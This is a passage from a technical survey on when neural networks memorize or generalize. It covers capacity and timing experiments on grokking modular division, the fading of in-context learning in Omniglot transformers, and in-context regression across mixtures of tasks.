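### Small networks that could memorize but don't

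Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested whether capacity determines when a network memorizes first. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the possible pairs for division modulo a prime p. They used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network at each step.

The first experiment measured capacity on random labels, using 96 runs of networks with roughly 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. The measured capacity was 0.785 bits per parameter, less than a quarter of what Morris and colleagues found. Strong weight decay and dropout probably account for part of the difference, since both make labels harder to store.

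For p = 113, there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 possible divisions, because nothing can be divided by zero. Half of them, 6,328, form the training set. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so a random answer carries log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits. The whole training set then carries

6,328 × 6.85 ≈ 43,300 bits

and at 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store it.

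Many networks above this size generalized at once rather than memorizing first, so capacity alone does not determine the order. For p = 107, the same calculation gives about 49,000 parameters, but at least one of ten networks with 137,000 parameters generalized without delay. For several primes, the smallest networks to reach near-perfect accuracy on both training and test pairs were slightly below the calculated size, so they must have learned something more compact than a table of answers.

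These results limit the claim by Morris and colleagues that generalization begins when capacity runs out. Division has a short rule that a small network can find early, while much of what a language model learns from text has no such rule. The results also contradict the idea that a network memorizes first whenever it can, because these networks had enough capacity to memorize first and didn't.

### A race between two times

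Song and Ye propose that what matters is which solution training reaches first. For each prime p and number of parameters P, they measure two times in epochs:

- Memorization time, T_mem, is how long a network takes to reach 99% training accuracy on random data. The dataset has the same number of examples as the division training set, and its labels carry the same number of bits.
- Generalization time, T_gen, is how long a network takes to reach 99% test accuracy on division.

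The random data isolate memorization, as random labels did when Varma and colleagues measured efficiency. The control is imperfect because Song and Ye also randomized the inputs, and because two datasets with equal information may not be equally hard to learn.

Memorization time and generalization time (T_gen) both fall as networks grow, but memorization time falls faster. In small networks T_gen is shorter, so they should generalize at once. Above the size at which the two times are equal, a network should memorize first.

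To compare this with actual training, Song and Ye measured the delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and reaching 98% test accuracy in each division run. They counted the delay as zero if test accuracy reached its threshold first. A network size shows "consistent grokking" if all ten runs have a positive delay, and the smallest such size is the onset.

This is a much weaker requirement than grokking as Power and colleagues described it. Near the onset, the shortest delay among the ten runs was typically between one and five epochs, or fewer than 100 training steps. The theory therefore predicts which solution the network reaches first, but not the length of the delay.

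#### Formulas for the two times

Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time, using ten primes from 97 to 139:

T_mem = 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

T_gen = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here f is the share of the network's capacity that storing all the training labels would fill. Each formula accounts for about 87% of the variation in the logarithm of the time it predicts. An epoch covers about p²/2 examples, so it contains more training steps when p is larger. The negative exponent on p therefore doesn't mean that larger primes are easier.

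For p = 113, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters | Share of capacity, f | Memorization time (epochs) | Generalization time (epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.55 | 15,000 | 270 |
| 240,000 | 0.23 | 100 | 100 |
| 500,000 | 0.11 | 16 | 45 |

Networks begin to memorize first at about 240,000 parameters, more than four times the 55,000 needed to store the table. A network with 100,000 parameters has room for the whole table, but filling more than half of its capacity would take so long that it learns the rule first.

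Uncertainty about capacity in bits per parameter affects the storage calculation but not the predicted crossing. If the true capacity were twice the estimate, f would be half as large and the fitted exponent would double from 15.5 to 31, so every predicted time would stay the same.

Song and Ye offer a partial explanation for the exponential. Examples share weights, so an update that helps one can disturb others. Suppose that protecting each stored example removes a fraction c/P of an attempted update, where c is the number of directions the example constrains. After n examples, the expected fraction left is

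(1 − c/P)ⁿ ≈ e^(−nc/P)

If progress slows in proportion, memorization time grows exponentially with the number of examples per parameter. Setting c to one less than the number of possible answers gives an exponent between 11.6 and 15.4 for these primes, close to the fitted 15.5. The researchers made this comparison after fitting the formula and haven't measured c in their networks, so the comparison belongs to the first grade. They haven't derived how generalization time depends on size, but in a simpler network they analyzed, it varied far less with width.

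### How well the crossing predicts the onset

Across the ten primes, the rank correlation between the size at which the measured curves cross and the observed onset was 0.988. This is weak evidence on its own, because both sizes grow with the prime, and so would correlate well with almost anything else that does. Song and Ye therefore compared several regressions. Adding the crossing greatly improved the fit of a regression that already used the prime, and of one that used the storage calculation. Adding the prime to a regression that used the crossing brought no detectable improvement. The crossing thus seems to help predict the onset in a way that the size of the dataset doesn't, though ten primes are few for such comparisons.

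The predicted sizes were consistently too large. The median observed onset was about 32% below the measured crossing, so a predicted onset of 300,000 parameters would typically correspond to an observed onset of about 204,000. A researcher would need to measure this gap before correcting for it.

The tests are also less independent than they look. Song and Ye fitted and evaluated the regression models on the same ten primes. Generalization time and delay come from the same test-accuracy curves, with thresholds only one percentage point apart. Because both sides of the comparison use nearly the same test-accuracy measurement, the experiment mainly tests whether the time needed to fit random labels can stand in for the time needed to fit real divisions.

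The 32% gap suggests that the time a network takes to fit random labels is a biased substitute for the time it takes to memorize real divisions. At sizes between the observed onset and the crossing, a network reaches 99% training accuracy on division before it generalizes, but it generalizes sooner than a network of the same size can fit random labels. It must therefore fit real divisions faster than random labels, probably because a partly learned rule already gets some of the training answers right.

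The result also depends on how the researchers scored training accuracy. They measured it during each epoch with dropout on, but measured test accuracy after the epoch with dropout off. Scoring the random-label runs with the test procedure shortened memorization times by a factor of 2 to 14. That would move the crossing to smaller networks, and presumably the onset as well.

The measured crossing is impractical for forecasting the onset, because finding it requires training networks of many sizes on the division task until they generalize, and those runs already reveal the onset. Only the fitted formulas can forecast an onset before anyone trains on the task.

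### Primes too large for consistent grokking

The formulas lead to a surprising conclusion about larger primes. Memorization time never falls below 2.94 epochs, however large the network, while generalization time keeps falling toward zero. The two curves therefore cross twice, and consistent grokking should occur only at sizes between the crossings. If x stands for 15.5f, the crossings are the solutions of

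x − 1.11 ln x = R(p)

where R(p) collects the terms that don't depend on network size. The left side is smallest at x = 1.11, where it equals 0.99. R(p) falls as the prime grows and drops below this minimum at p ≈ 168. Beyond that point the curves no longer cross, and no network of any size should grok consistently. Resampling the ten primes gives a 95% interval of 149 to 193.

Experiments on larger primes partly agreed with the formulas. The range of sizes with consistent grokking shrank as the prime grew. For primes above 168, Song and Ye found five exceptions, three network sizes at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199. The 18 sizes originally chosen for p = 197 ran from 110,000 to 10 million parameters. A simple extrapolation of the earlier onsets would have put the onset well inside that range, at about 810,000 parameters, so the formulas did better than the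 extrapolation on this point.

The formulas also imply that training on a smaller share of the pairs should bring consistent grokking back, because there is less to memorize. At p = 197, this happened:

| Share of pairs used for training | Smallest network with consistent grokking |
|---|---|
| 50% | None found |
| 40% | About 760,000 parameters |
| 30% | About 210,000 |
| 25% | About 110,000 |

This is the most informative result at large primes because the amount to memorize changes while the arithmetic stays the same. But the reduced shares had only five runs per size, compared with ten at 50%.

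A model size counts as consistently grokking only if every run shows a delay, so the result can depend on the number of runs. At p = 197, a network with about 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two epochs in eight of ten runs and none in the other two. The same size counted as consistently grokking in a separate analysis with five runs. Some of the apparent disappearance of grokking therefore comes from applying a strict criterion to very short delays.

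A more serious problem for the formulas is that they predict no crossing at primes between 173 and 197, but Song and Ye measured both times at six primes in that range and the curves crossed at all six. The crossing at 197 was uncertain, appearing in only 84% of resampled datasets. At primes from 149 to 167, the formulas had placed the crossing within a factor of 1.24 of the measured size. Since the two times still cross above 168, a failure to cross there can't explain why consistent grokking is rare at large primes.

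The figure of 168 also depends on a choice made during fitting. At that prime, the two curves should just touch at a network of 1.8 million parameters, whose capacity the labels would fill to only 7%. But the researchers fitted the memorization formula to cases above 22%. They also report a fit over the whole measured range, from 2% to 51%:

T_mem = 12.07 × e^(11.1f)

Using this version in the same equation moves the endpoint to about 117, even though networks grokked consistently at 127, 131, 137 and 139. Generalization time is no more reliable at this end, because very wide networks trained at the same learning rate generalized more slowly instead of continuing to speed up.

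On the grading scale for these theories, the narrowing of the grokking region is a second-grade, qualitative success. The endpoint is an attempt at the third grade because it forecasts a number outside the fitted range. The forecast was roughly right, but Song and Ye describe their comparison of the fitted formulas with larger primes as retrospective, and the formulas' explanation of why grokking disappears didn't hold up.

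### Other training settings

The gap between crossing and onset depends on the training settings and the task. The table lists the settings that had a consistent set of runs and for which Song and Ye could locate both sizes at four or more primes.

| Setting | Primes with both sizes located | Median onset relative to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 10 of 10 | 32% below |
| Training on 40% of the pairs | 5 of 5 | 40% below |
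| Training on 30% of the pairs | 5 of 5 | 55% below |
| Weight decay 0.3 instead of 1 | 6 of 6 | 60% below |
| Weight decay 0.03 | 4 of 6 | 66% below |
| Learning rate 0.0003 instead of 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 23% below |
| Addition instead of division | 5 of 5 | 59% below |
| Multiplication instead of division | 5 of 5 | 60% below |

Within each setting, the crossing ranked the primes in almost exactly the right order, but a correction measured in one setting would give the wrong size in another. For example, a researcher who applied the 32% reduction from division to addition would still overestimate the onset by about two thirds. Song and Ye conclude that quantitative predictions need recalibrating for each training setting and task, so the theory doesn't reach the fourth grade.

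Outside the main set-up, they could locate both sizes in only 2 of 25 cases when they varied the number of layers, and in 5 of 15 when they varied the scale of the initial weights. Often the measured curves didn't cross, or a smaller network had runs that ended before its delay was clear. For addition and multiplication, the crossing did not detectably improve on a model that used only the prime and the task. The crossing has therefore been shown to outperform simpler predictors only for division in the main set-up.

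### Memorization inside the generalization time

Memorization and generalization times are easiest to compare when each is measured separately. Training on random labels isolates memorization time, but generalization time is measured in networks that can also memorize while they learn the rule. Memorization could slow generalization by reducing the loss that drives learning, or the two solutions could share features that help both. Song and Ye acknowledge that they haven't separated these effects.

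Their measurements of internal features show that memorization and generalization can overlap. Like the addition circuit of Nanda and colleagues, the division networks rely on a few periodic patterns. Removing the strongest four to nine patterns from the output weights cut median accuracy from 99.5% to 53.4%, while keeping only those patterns left it at 94.0%. In one network with about 554,000 parameters, trained on division modulo 113, the patterns that would later dominate were already 1.5 times as strong as average by epoch 25. Training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55, and test accuracy did so at epoch 95. The network had begun to learn the rule before it finished fitting its training data, so its generalization time includes the effect of any help or hindrance from memorization.

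## In-context learning that appears and then fades

Some transformers learn a general method of answering from examples in their input early in training, then lose it to a solution that relies on stored answers, while the training loss keeps falling. In contrast, a network that learns to add while training on a fixed set of sums normally keeps that ability however long training continues.

### Two ways to label a character

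Most experiments on this kind of transience use Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. The model receives a sequence of drawings, each followed by its numeric label, and then one more drawing, the query. It must predict the query's label.

Suppose the character gamma always has the label 23. A sequence shows a drawing of gamma followed by 23, another character followed by 24, and a second drawing of gamma as the query. With in-context learning, the model finds the earlier drawing that resembles the query and copies the label after it. With in-weights learning, it uses the association between gamma and 23 stored in its weights. Every character keeps its label throughout training, so both methods give the right answer.

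In-context learning is the generalizing solution because it also works on new characters and new labels, while in-weights learning is the memorizing one. Two kinds of test sequence distinguish them. The first randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, so stored labels don't help and guessing is right 50% of the time. The second leaves the query's character out of the context, so the model can't copy its label from there.

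In-context learning and memorization compete only if labels repeat. In the main experiments of *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), each of about 410 million training contexts has its own rule for assigning labels. No network could store that many rules, so memorization can't compete with in-context learning there.

### Data that favor copying

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of the data lead a model to use its context. They trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labeled drawings and a query. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings show the query's character and three show one other character, so the model can't simply choose the most frequent label. In the remaining sequences, the drawings are random and the query's character rarely appears.

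In-context learning became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose, and in-weights learning became weaker. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect. Giving each character several possible labels, but using only one of them within a sequence, did too. More varied drawings of each character also favored in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. Variation makes characters harder to recognize, but it hurt the recall of stored labels more than the copying of labels from the context.

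When all characters were equally common, no model kept both abilities. Other models were trained with each character's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, roughly as with words in natural language. There were 12,800 characters, obtained by rotating and mirroring the originals, and the ten most common made up about 29% of draws. These models remembered the labels of those ten and still copied labels for new characters, but they never memorized the labels of rare characters. Recurrent networks of the same size, which read a sequence one element at a time, didn't learn to use the context at all.

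Some of the transformers used in-context learning early in training and later moved away from it. The obvious explanation is that these models also trained on sequences that didn't contain the query's character, and copying from the context can't solve those.

### Longer training

The obvious explanation fails for the runs that Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They used the 12-layer set-up with 1,600 characters and made every sequence bursty, so copying could solve the whole training task. Stephanie Chan's group had stopped such runs after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning peaked, but the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. In-context learning peaked and then disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights test rose slowly.

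The model hardly ever saw the same sequence twice, because there are about 10²⁷ possible sequences and a run used fewer than two billion. It could instead memorize the labels of the 32,000 individual drawings, which recurred constantly.

Aaditya Singh and colleagues then changed the data and the model, with two runs for each setting.

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Fading |
|---|---|---|
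| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character (10 to 20) | Higher | Faster |
| Moderately skewed frequencies (exponent 1) | Much later | Slower |
| Strongly skewed frequencies (exponent 2) | Never appears | – |
| More layers | No consistent effect | About the same |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Slower |

The number of characters affected in-context learning more than the amount of data did. Both 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each and 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each give 256,000 labeled drawings, but in-context learning peaked higher and faded more slowly with the larger set of characters. The researchers suggest this is because each character appears less often in the larger set.

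In-context learning also faded when word-fragment embeddings from LLaMA, a family of language models, replaced the drawings. This happened on all eight datasets built this way, though with one set of initial weights in-context learning never appeared.

None of these changes stopped the fading, but L2 regularization apparently did. As the penalty grew, in-context learning declined more slowly until no decline was visible within the run, and in-weights accuracy faded instead. The decline returned at strengths above 0.0001. In-weights accuracy stayed near zero in those runs, so the model was losing in-context learning without gaining in-weights learning.

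The researchers also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. Applying it only to the attention layers didn't prevent the fading, but applying it only to the image encoder or only to the MLP layers reduced it. MLP layers process each position in the sequence separately, and earlier research had identified them as a store of facts. The researchers took these results as evidence that in-context learning fades because it competes with labels stored in those layers.

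In-context learning can also be transient outside Omniglot. In *Dual Process Learning* (2024), models' ability to use context with random, unfamiliar tokens peaked early and then declined under every data distribution tested, in both a synthetic and a more naturalistic task. Under most of those distributions, however, the models still used context to some extent for tokens they had trained on. A test with new symbols can therefore make in-context learning look completely lost when the model has stopped using context only for unfamiliar input.

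### What circuit efficiency explains

Varma and colleagues proposed that circuit efficiency explains the 2023 results. In-context learning is a general algorithm, so with enough data it should need smaller weights than stored labels to produce the same logits, and weight decay should therefore favor it. They proposed this after seeing the results, which puts it in the first grade.

The effect of L2 regularization on the whole network is in the direction the theory predicts, and Singh and colleagues inferred that in-context learning is the solution with the smaller norm. But nobody measured the norm per logit of either circuit. The return of fading under a strong penalty is also compatible with the theory, since a strong enough penalty can outweigh the benefit of maintaining any working circuit.

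The other results are weaker evidence for the efficiency explanation than they seem. More characters mean more labels to store, which should make memorization less efficient, but the runs with more characters had no regularization to favor the more efficient circuit. A simpler explanation for the slower fading is that more labels take longer to memorize. Applying weight decay only to the MLP layers is also a weak test, because if those layers hold the stored labels, the penalty discourages memorization regardless of which circuit is more efficient overall.

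The fading without any regularization is harder to explain. Varma and colleagues attribute grokking without weight decay to an additional effect that should have preserved in-context learning in the Omniglot runs. A stronger effect must have counteracted it.

Singh and colleagues proposed a possible explanation in 2023. Attention, the operation a transformer uses to look up earlier parts of its input, spreads its weight over several positions, including some of the wrong drawings, so a copied answer is never completely certain. Cross-entropy loss continues to favor greater certainty, which stored labels might provide. If this is right, the two solutions don't fit the training data equally well, although the efficiency comparison assumes they can. Which solution prevails under weight decay would then depend on whether the penalty is strong enough to outweigh the lower loss of the stored labels.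 The gradual flattening of the decline fits such a balance, though weak regularization might also just slow the switch. The effect of regularization may not be general, since in one minimal model regularization causes transience.

### A gate between memory and context

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, developed the idea of unequal accuracy into a theory. This group, led by Bryan Chan, models a network as a mixture of two predictors:

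answer = p × (stored answer) + (1 − p) × (copied answer)

The gate p lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by input. The best gate always selects the predictor with the lower expected error.

The stored answer comes from a table with a separate entry for each query, which improves each time the query appears. With C possible labels and N appearances, a good estimator exceeds the lowest possible loss by about

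((C − 1)/2) × (ln N)/N

With ten labels, the loss of the stored answer is 0.67 after a character has appeared 20 times, 0.21 after 100 and 0.03 after 1,000. The copied answer is an average of the labels in the context, with more weight on examples that resemble the query. Irrelevant labels always receive some weight, so the loss of the copied answer cannot fall below a certain floor. With eight examples in the context, four of them irrelevant, that floor is about 0.13 under the researchers' illustrative settings. The loss of the stored answer would fall below it after roughly 200 appearances. The model should therefore copy while a character is unfamiliar and stop copying once it has seen the character enough times.

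The gate has no direct access to expected errors, but the model predicts each new training example before learning from it, so the example also works as a test. The researchers prove that simple gradient methods can use the losses on these examples to perform almost as well as the best fixed gate. The proof does not account for the difficulty of learning to copy.

The theory also covers labels that are sometimes wrong. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each example's label is flipped with probability 0.1. If the flips are independent, a memorizing model is wrong 10% of the time. A model that copies one earlier label is wrong 18% of the time, because it errs whenever either the copied label or the target label is flipped, but not both. If the two labels always flip together, the copying model makes no errors, while the memorizing model is still wrong 10% of the time.

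Small transformers mostly behaved as expected. On a synthetic task with five common and five rare classes, in-context learning faded sooner for the common classes. It lasted longer when there were 95 rare classes, and it never faded when the inputs were noisy enough. Earlier work had reported several of these patterns but not the effect of wrong labels, so the wrong-label test belongs in the second grade. The transformer used its context until a model trained to rely on memory became as accurate as one trained to copy.

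In an experiment on Omniglot, 20 characters were common and 1,603 were rare. In-context learning emerged only for the rare ones. Each common character appeared about 200 times within the first few hundred training steps, while each rare one took 100,000 steps to appear as often.

One result went against the theory. With very noisy drawings, the transformer lost in-context learning as the dataset grew, even though the memory-based model never became more accurate than the copying one. The comparison also has a weakness, because a model trained with helpful context can still memorize, as some of the supposed copying models apparently did.

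Bryan Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where a person lives. They then told both the original and fine-tuned models that each person lived in an invented city, and asked the questions again. The original model answered with the invented city all eight times. The fine-tuned model did so four times, answered with the memorized city twice and produced a garbled name twice. Because the fine-tuning questions had no useful context, this is evidence that memorization can override context, rather than an example of a model abandoning a method that still worked.

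The theory doesn't settle the case that made the 2023 results surprising, where both methods can solve every training example. The researchers trained models on two such tasks for millions of steps. In-context learning persisted on the synthetic task and partly faded on Omniglot. They couldn't determine which predictor was more accurate on either task, so neither outcome tests the theory.

### A hybrid strategy

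Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied the internals of a model small enough to analyze, with two attention layers and no MLP layers. Each sequence contained only two labeled drawings and a query, and one of the drawings always showed the same character as the query. Training used 12,800 characters.

They added two tests to the usual pair. One puts the right label in the context but next to the wrong drawing, so a model can't find it by matching pictures. The other swaps the two labels in the context. A model that copies the label next to the matching drawing gives the swapped label, and one that relies on what it has stored gives the original.

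In-context learning dominated early. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted until the model chose the original label almost every time. But it hadn't simply memorized the labels, because it named the correct one of the 12,800 only 0.08% of the time when that label was missing from the context. When the correct label was present but beside the wrong drawing, the model chose it over the other one 98.7% of the time.

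The final strategy was therefore a hybrid, which the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning. The model uses associations stored in its weights to identify the query's label among those in the context, then copies that label regardless of which drawing it accompanies.

The hybrid uses much of the same machinery as in-context learning. In-context learning typically relies on an induction circuit, in which a first-layer attention head adds information about each drawing to the label that follows it. A second-layer head then finds the label whose drawing resembles the query and copies it. In the hybrid, the second layer still finds and copies a matching label, but the first-layer heads attend to the label itself instead of the preceding drawing. These heads may be converting each label into a typical picture of its character, though the researchers couldn't verify this directly.

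### Swapping weights between checkpoints

The switch happened almost entirely in the first layer. The researchers showed this by combining weights saved at different times in the same run. When they replaced every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training, all but the earliest checkpoints behaved as they had before, including those from the period of in-context learning. When they instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second from later ones, the behavior stayed as it was when the first layer was saved.

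The shared second layer could also explain why in-context learning appears at all when training doesn't favor it in the long run. To test this, the researchers trained networks on sequences with labels reassigned at random each time, a task that only in-context learning can solve. They fixed the second layer and the output weights at values taken from other runs and trained the rest of the network.

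| Source of the fixed weights | In-context learning |
|---|---|
| None (the whole network learns) | Stuck on a long plateau |
| End of the standard run | Learned quickly |
| Middle of a run that only the hybrid can solve (9.8 to 31.5 million sequences) | Learned |
| Earlier or later in that run | Not learned |

The third row is the most convincing because its weights came from a network that had never benefited from in-context learning. A partly formed hybrid evidently supplies a component that in-context learning needs, but a fully formed one blocks it. In-context learning appeared briefly in networks moved early from the hybrid-only run to ordinary bursty data, and never in those moved late.

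They also ruled out two other explanations. When they prevented the first layer from attending to the preceding drawing, in-context learning never appeared, but the hybrid developed on nearly the same schedule, so the hybrid doesn't need in-context learning to develop first. When they disabled the three first-layer heads responsible for in-context learning from the start of training, other heads took over after a slight delay, so in-context learning didn't emerge just because of those three heads' initial weights.

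The researchers call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In efficiency theory, by contrast, each circuit has its own weights, so one circuit can't help another form.

### A toy loss with shared parts

They summarized this account in a toy model that learns four lists of numbers, a, b, c and d, by gradient descent. In-context learning needs a, b and c to reach their target values, marked with asterisks below, and the hybrid needs d, b and c. The errors of the two mechanisms are

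E₁ = ‖a* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₂ = ‖d* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

where ⊗ multiplies the lists together in every combination of entries, so a mechanism works only if all three of its parts are right. The total loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + γ × ‖a ⊗ d‖²

The shared lists b and c represent the second layer. The last term represents competition in the first layer by increasing the loss when a and d are both present. Because the errors are multiplied, either mechanism alone can remove most of the loss, but if μ is positive, some loss remains when only in-context learning works. The researchers gave d 160 entries and the other lists 20 each to make the hybrid slower to learn.

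They set both μ and γ to 0.1 and scaled the terms so that a completely missing mechanism has an error of about 1. The loss then takes roughly these values:

| Mechanisms learned | Loss |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.1 |
| Hybrid only | 0 |

In-context learning forms first because *a* is short, and it removes most of the loss. A small amount of *d* then lowers the loss further, because its benefit at first grows faster than the penalty from competition. As *d* grows, keeping *a* adds more to the loss than it removes, and in-context learning disappears.

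The toy model reproduces a known curve with speeds and preferences chosen by hand, so it again falls in the first grade. But it also showed a brief rise in the hybrid's error while in-context learning was forming, which the researchers hadn't deliberately built in. When they re-examined the transformer's loss, they found a similar bump, which they don't fully understand.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, have since tried to derive such low-dimensional descriptions instead of assuming them. They prove that for a broad class of tasks, an attention-based transformer that starts within a small set of weight settings stays there under gradient descent. A few interpretable quantities then describe its whole training, and they use these to prove how the data affect the competition between in-context and in-weights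 learning. Their experiments suggest that networks starting elsewhere move toward this set, but they didn't prove it. They also found that the initial weights determine which of several in-context circuits wins. This is compatible with the result of disabling heads, which concerned whether in-context learning would appear at all.

### Making in-context learning last

In the toy model, μ controls which mechanism dominates in the long run. If μ is zero, in-context learning, the faster mechanism, brings the loss to zero on its own and remains dominant permanently. The researchers therefore looked for a change in the data that would remove the hybrid's advantage in the transformer.

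They reasoned that copying is harder because the context and the query usually show different drawings of the same character, while the hybrid matches the query to a label that never varies. So they made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each character still had 20 drawings across the training data, which left the hybrid's task unchanged.

In the two-layer model, in-context learning now appeared and stayed. It also showed no sign of declining when the test was repeated in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, with all three matching drawings made identical to the query. This second result is weaker because in-context learning hadn't completely faded in the ordinary 12-layer run by the time training stopped.

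The prediction meets the second grade because the researchers derived the direction of the effect before running the experiment. But it doesn't single out cooperation as the cause, because the 2023 idea about imprecise attention and Bryan Chan's gate also imply that an easier match should help in-context learning survive. The evidence for cooperation comes from the weight-swapping experiments.

Results from small models can also depend on details of the architecture and training data. In two-layer models, in-context learning appeared with only one of the three position encodings tried. When the researchers added MLP layers and trained on five drawings per character, in-context learning faded and then came back, so they made no claims about which strategy those models would use in the long run.

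### The wrong competitor

According to the 2023 paper, in-context learning competed with pure in-weights learning. The paper's main test for in-weights learning left the right label out of the context, which disables the hybrid. This explains why accuracy on the test rose so slowly even though the model was solving every training example. There was already a clue in an appendix, where accuracy rose sooner when the researchers put the right label back beside a wrong drawing. They attributed this to copying and suggested that models might combine stored and contextual information, but they kept the original test for their main results.

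The mistake limits what some of the other 2023 experiments can show. To explain why wider models kept in-context learning for longer, Singh and colleagues had trained models on sequences that only pure in-weights learning could solve. Greater width helped on these sequences, and they concluded that it reduced competition between the two circuits. But that control tested a strategy that hardly contributes to the final behavior, at least in the two-layer model. The experiments with weight decay on MLP layers should also be re-examined, because the two-layer model has no MLP layers and still loses in-context learning.

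The hybrid also changes the comparison that efficiency theory would have to make. A pure memorizer must pick one label out of 12,800, whereas the hybrid only has to pick the best fit among the labels in its context. That should take less stored information per character, so the hybrid could remain efficient at numbers of characters where full memorization would not. Varma and colleagues measured how efficiently networks memorize sums by training them on random labels. A similar measurement for the Omniglot task would require networks trained on the hybrid alone, and researchers would have to decide how to count the second-layer weights that both strategies use.

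## Mixtures of tasks: long-run preference or a race

In the character-labeling experiments, researchers had to infer a model's strategy from special tests, and at first they mistook a hybrid strategy for pure memorization. In other tasks, researchers can calculate exactly what a perfect memorizer and a perfect generalizer would answer, then measure how close a network comes to each. Work on these tasks has produced two kinds of explanation. One is that training moves toward whichever solution the data so far favor. The other is that the two solutions race, and the first to form removes most of the pressure to learn the other.

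### Two ideal predictors

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on regression problems. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples. Each example was a list of eight random numbers followed by an output, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined the task and stayed the same throughout a sequence. The model had to estimate them from the earlier examples to predict the next output.

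The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution before training, and the number of tasks in this set is the task diversity. Every sequence uses one of these tasks with new inputs and noise, so a network can memorize the tasks but not the sequences.

The memorizing predictor knows only the training tasks. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to

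e^(−(sum of squared errors so far) / (2 × noise variance))

so that tasks which fit the earlier examples count for more. The generalizing predictor knows only the distribution that the tasks came from. For normally distributed coefficients, the best predictor of this kind is ridge regression.

An example with a single coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks have coefficients 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and the first example has input 1 and output 2.2. The first task's prediction is off by 1.2 and the second's by 0.8, so the memorizing predictor gives them weights of 17% and 83% and estimates the coefficient as 2.66. Ridge regression estimates it as 2.2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.76. If the true coefficient is 2.2, further examples move the ridge estimate toward 2.2, while the memorizing predictor's estimate settles on 3, the closer of the two training coefficients.

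On the training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible expected loss at any finite diversity. Its advantage shrinks as diversity grows, because a large set of tasks resembles the distribution it came from. A network that behaves like ridge regression therefore has a higher expected training loss than the memorizing predictor, and a theory has to explain why training would produce such a network.

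### A threshold in the number of tasks

An eight-layer transformer matched the memorizing predictor with up to about 64 tasks. As the number of tasks grew beyond that, the transformer moved toward ridge regression, and it did so with far fewer tasks than the memorizing predictor does.

Raventós and colleagues held the number of tasks fixed and increased the number of sequences per task to see which predictor the network would approach. More sequences brought the network closer to the memorizing predictor below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. The threshold was the same whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or from more training steps. The researchers concluded that the network's behavior changes sharply at the threshold.

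More layers, a wider network, or more coefficients per task raised the threshold, while stronger weight decay lowered it considerably. In modular addition, by contrast, the strength of weight decay left the critical dataset size almost unchanged. Efficiency theory explains this by assuming that both circuits fit the training data equally well. With mixtures of tasks, the memorizing predictor fits better. If ridge regression needs smaller weights, stronger weight decay can outweigh that advantage, so the threshold should depend on the strength of weight decay.

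A four-layer transformer had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks. Up to 1,024 tasks, the step at which it came closest to ridge regression grew in proportion to

(number of tasks)^0.47

so doubling the number of tasks multiplied the time by about 1.4. With more tasks than that, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended, later than this law predicted. Raventós and colleagues took the break as a sign that training works differently above the threshold. But a run of 500,000 or 2 million steps can't distinguish a network that never turns back from one that turns back after the run ends.

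### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and transience with one formula. They trained transformers on regression, a labeling task and an urn task. In the urn task, each urn contains several types of ball in fixed proportions, and the model sees balls drawn from one urn and predicts the next. The memorizing predictor works out which training urns the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each type, adds one to every count and converts the counts to proportions. With eight types, and three red balls among the first eight draws, it gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(8 + 8), or 25%.

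The researchers describe a network's answer as a blend:

answer = p × (memorizing predictor) + (1 − p) × (generalizing predictor)

They set p to the probability that a statistician initially biased toward simple predictors would assign to the memorizing predictor after seeing the same training data. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of memorizing are then the log odds before any data plus the evidence from the data.

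Each training sequence adds the generalizing predictor's loss minus the memorizing predictor's loss to the log odds. An ideal learner would therefore accumulate evidence in proportion to the number of sequences, but networks learn less from later sequences. The researchers assume that loss falls as a power law, so that step n counts for only n^(−α). The total evidence therefore grows as steps^(1 − α). If α is 0.5, four times as many steps provide only twice as much evidence. A constant γ absorbs the remaining factors. One of these factors, the predictor's own loss, changes with diversity, but the researchers treat γ as fixed within each set of runs.

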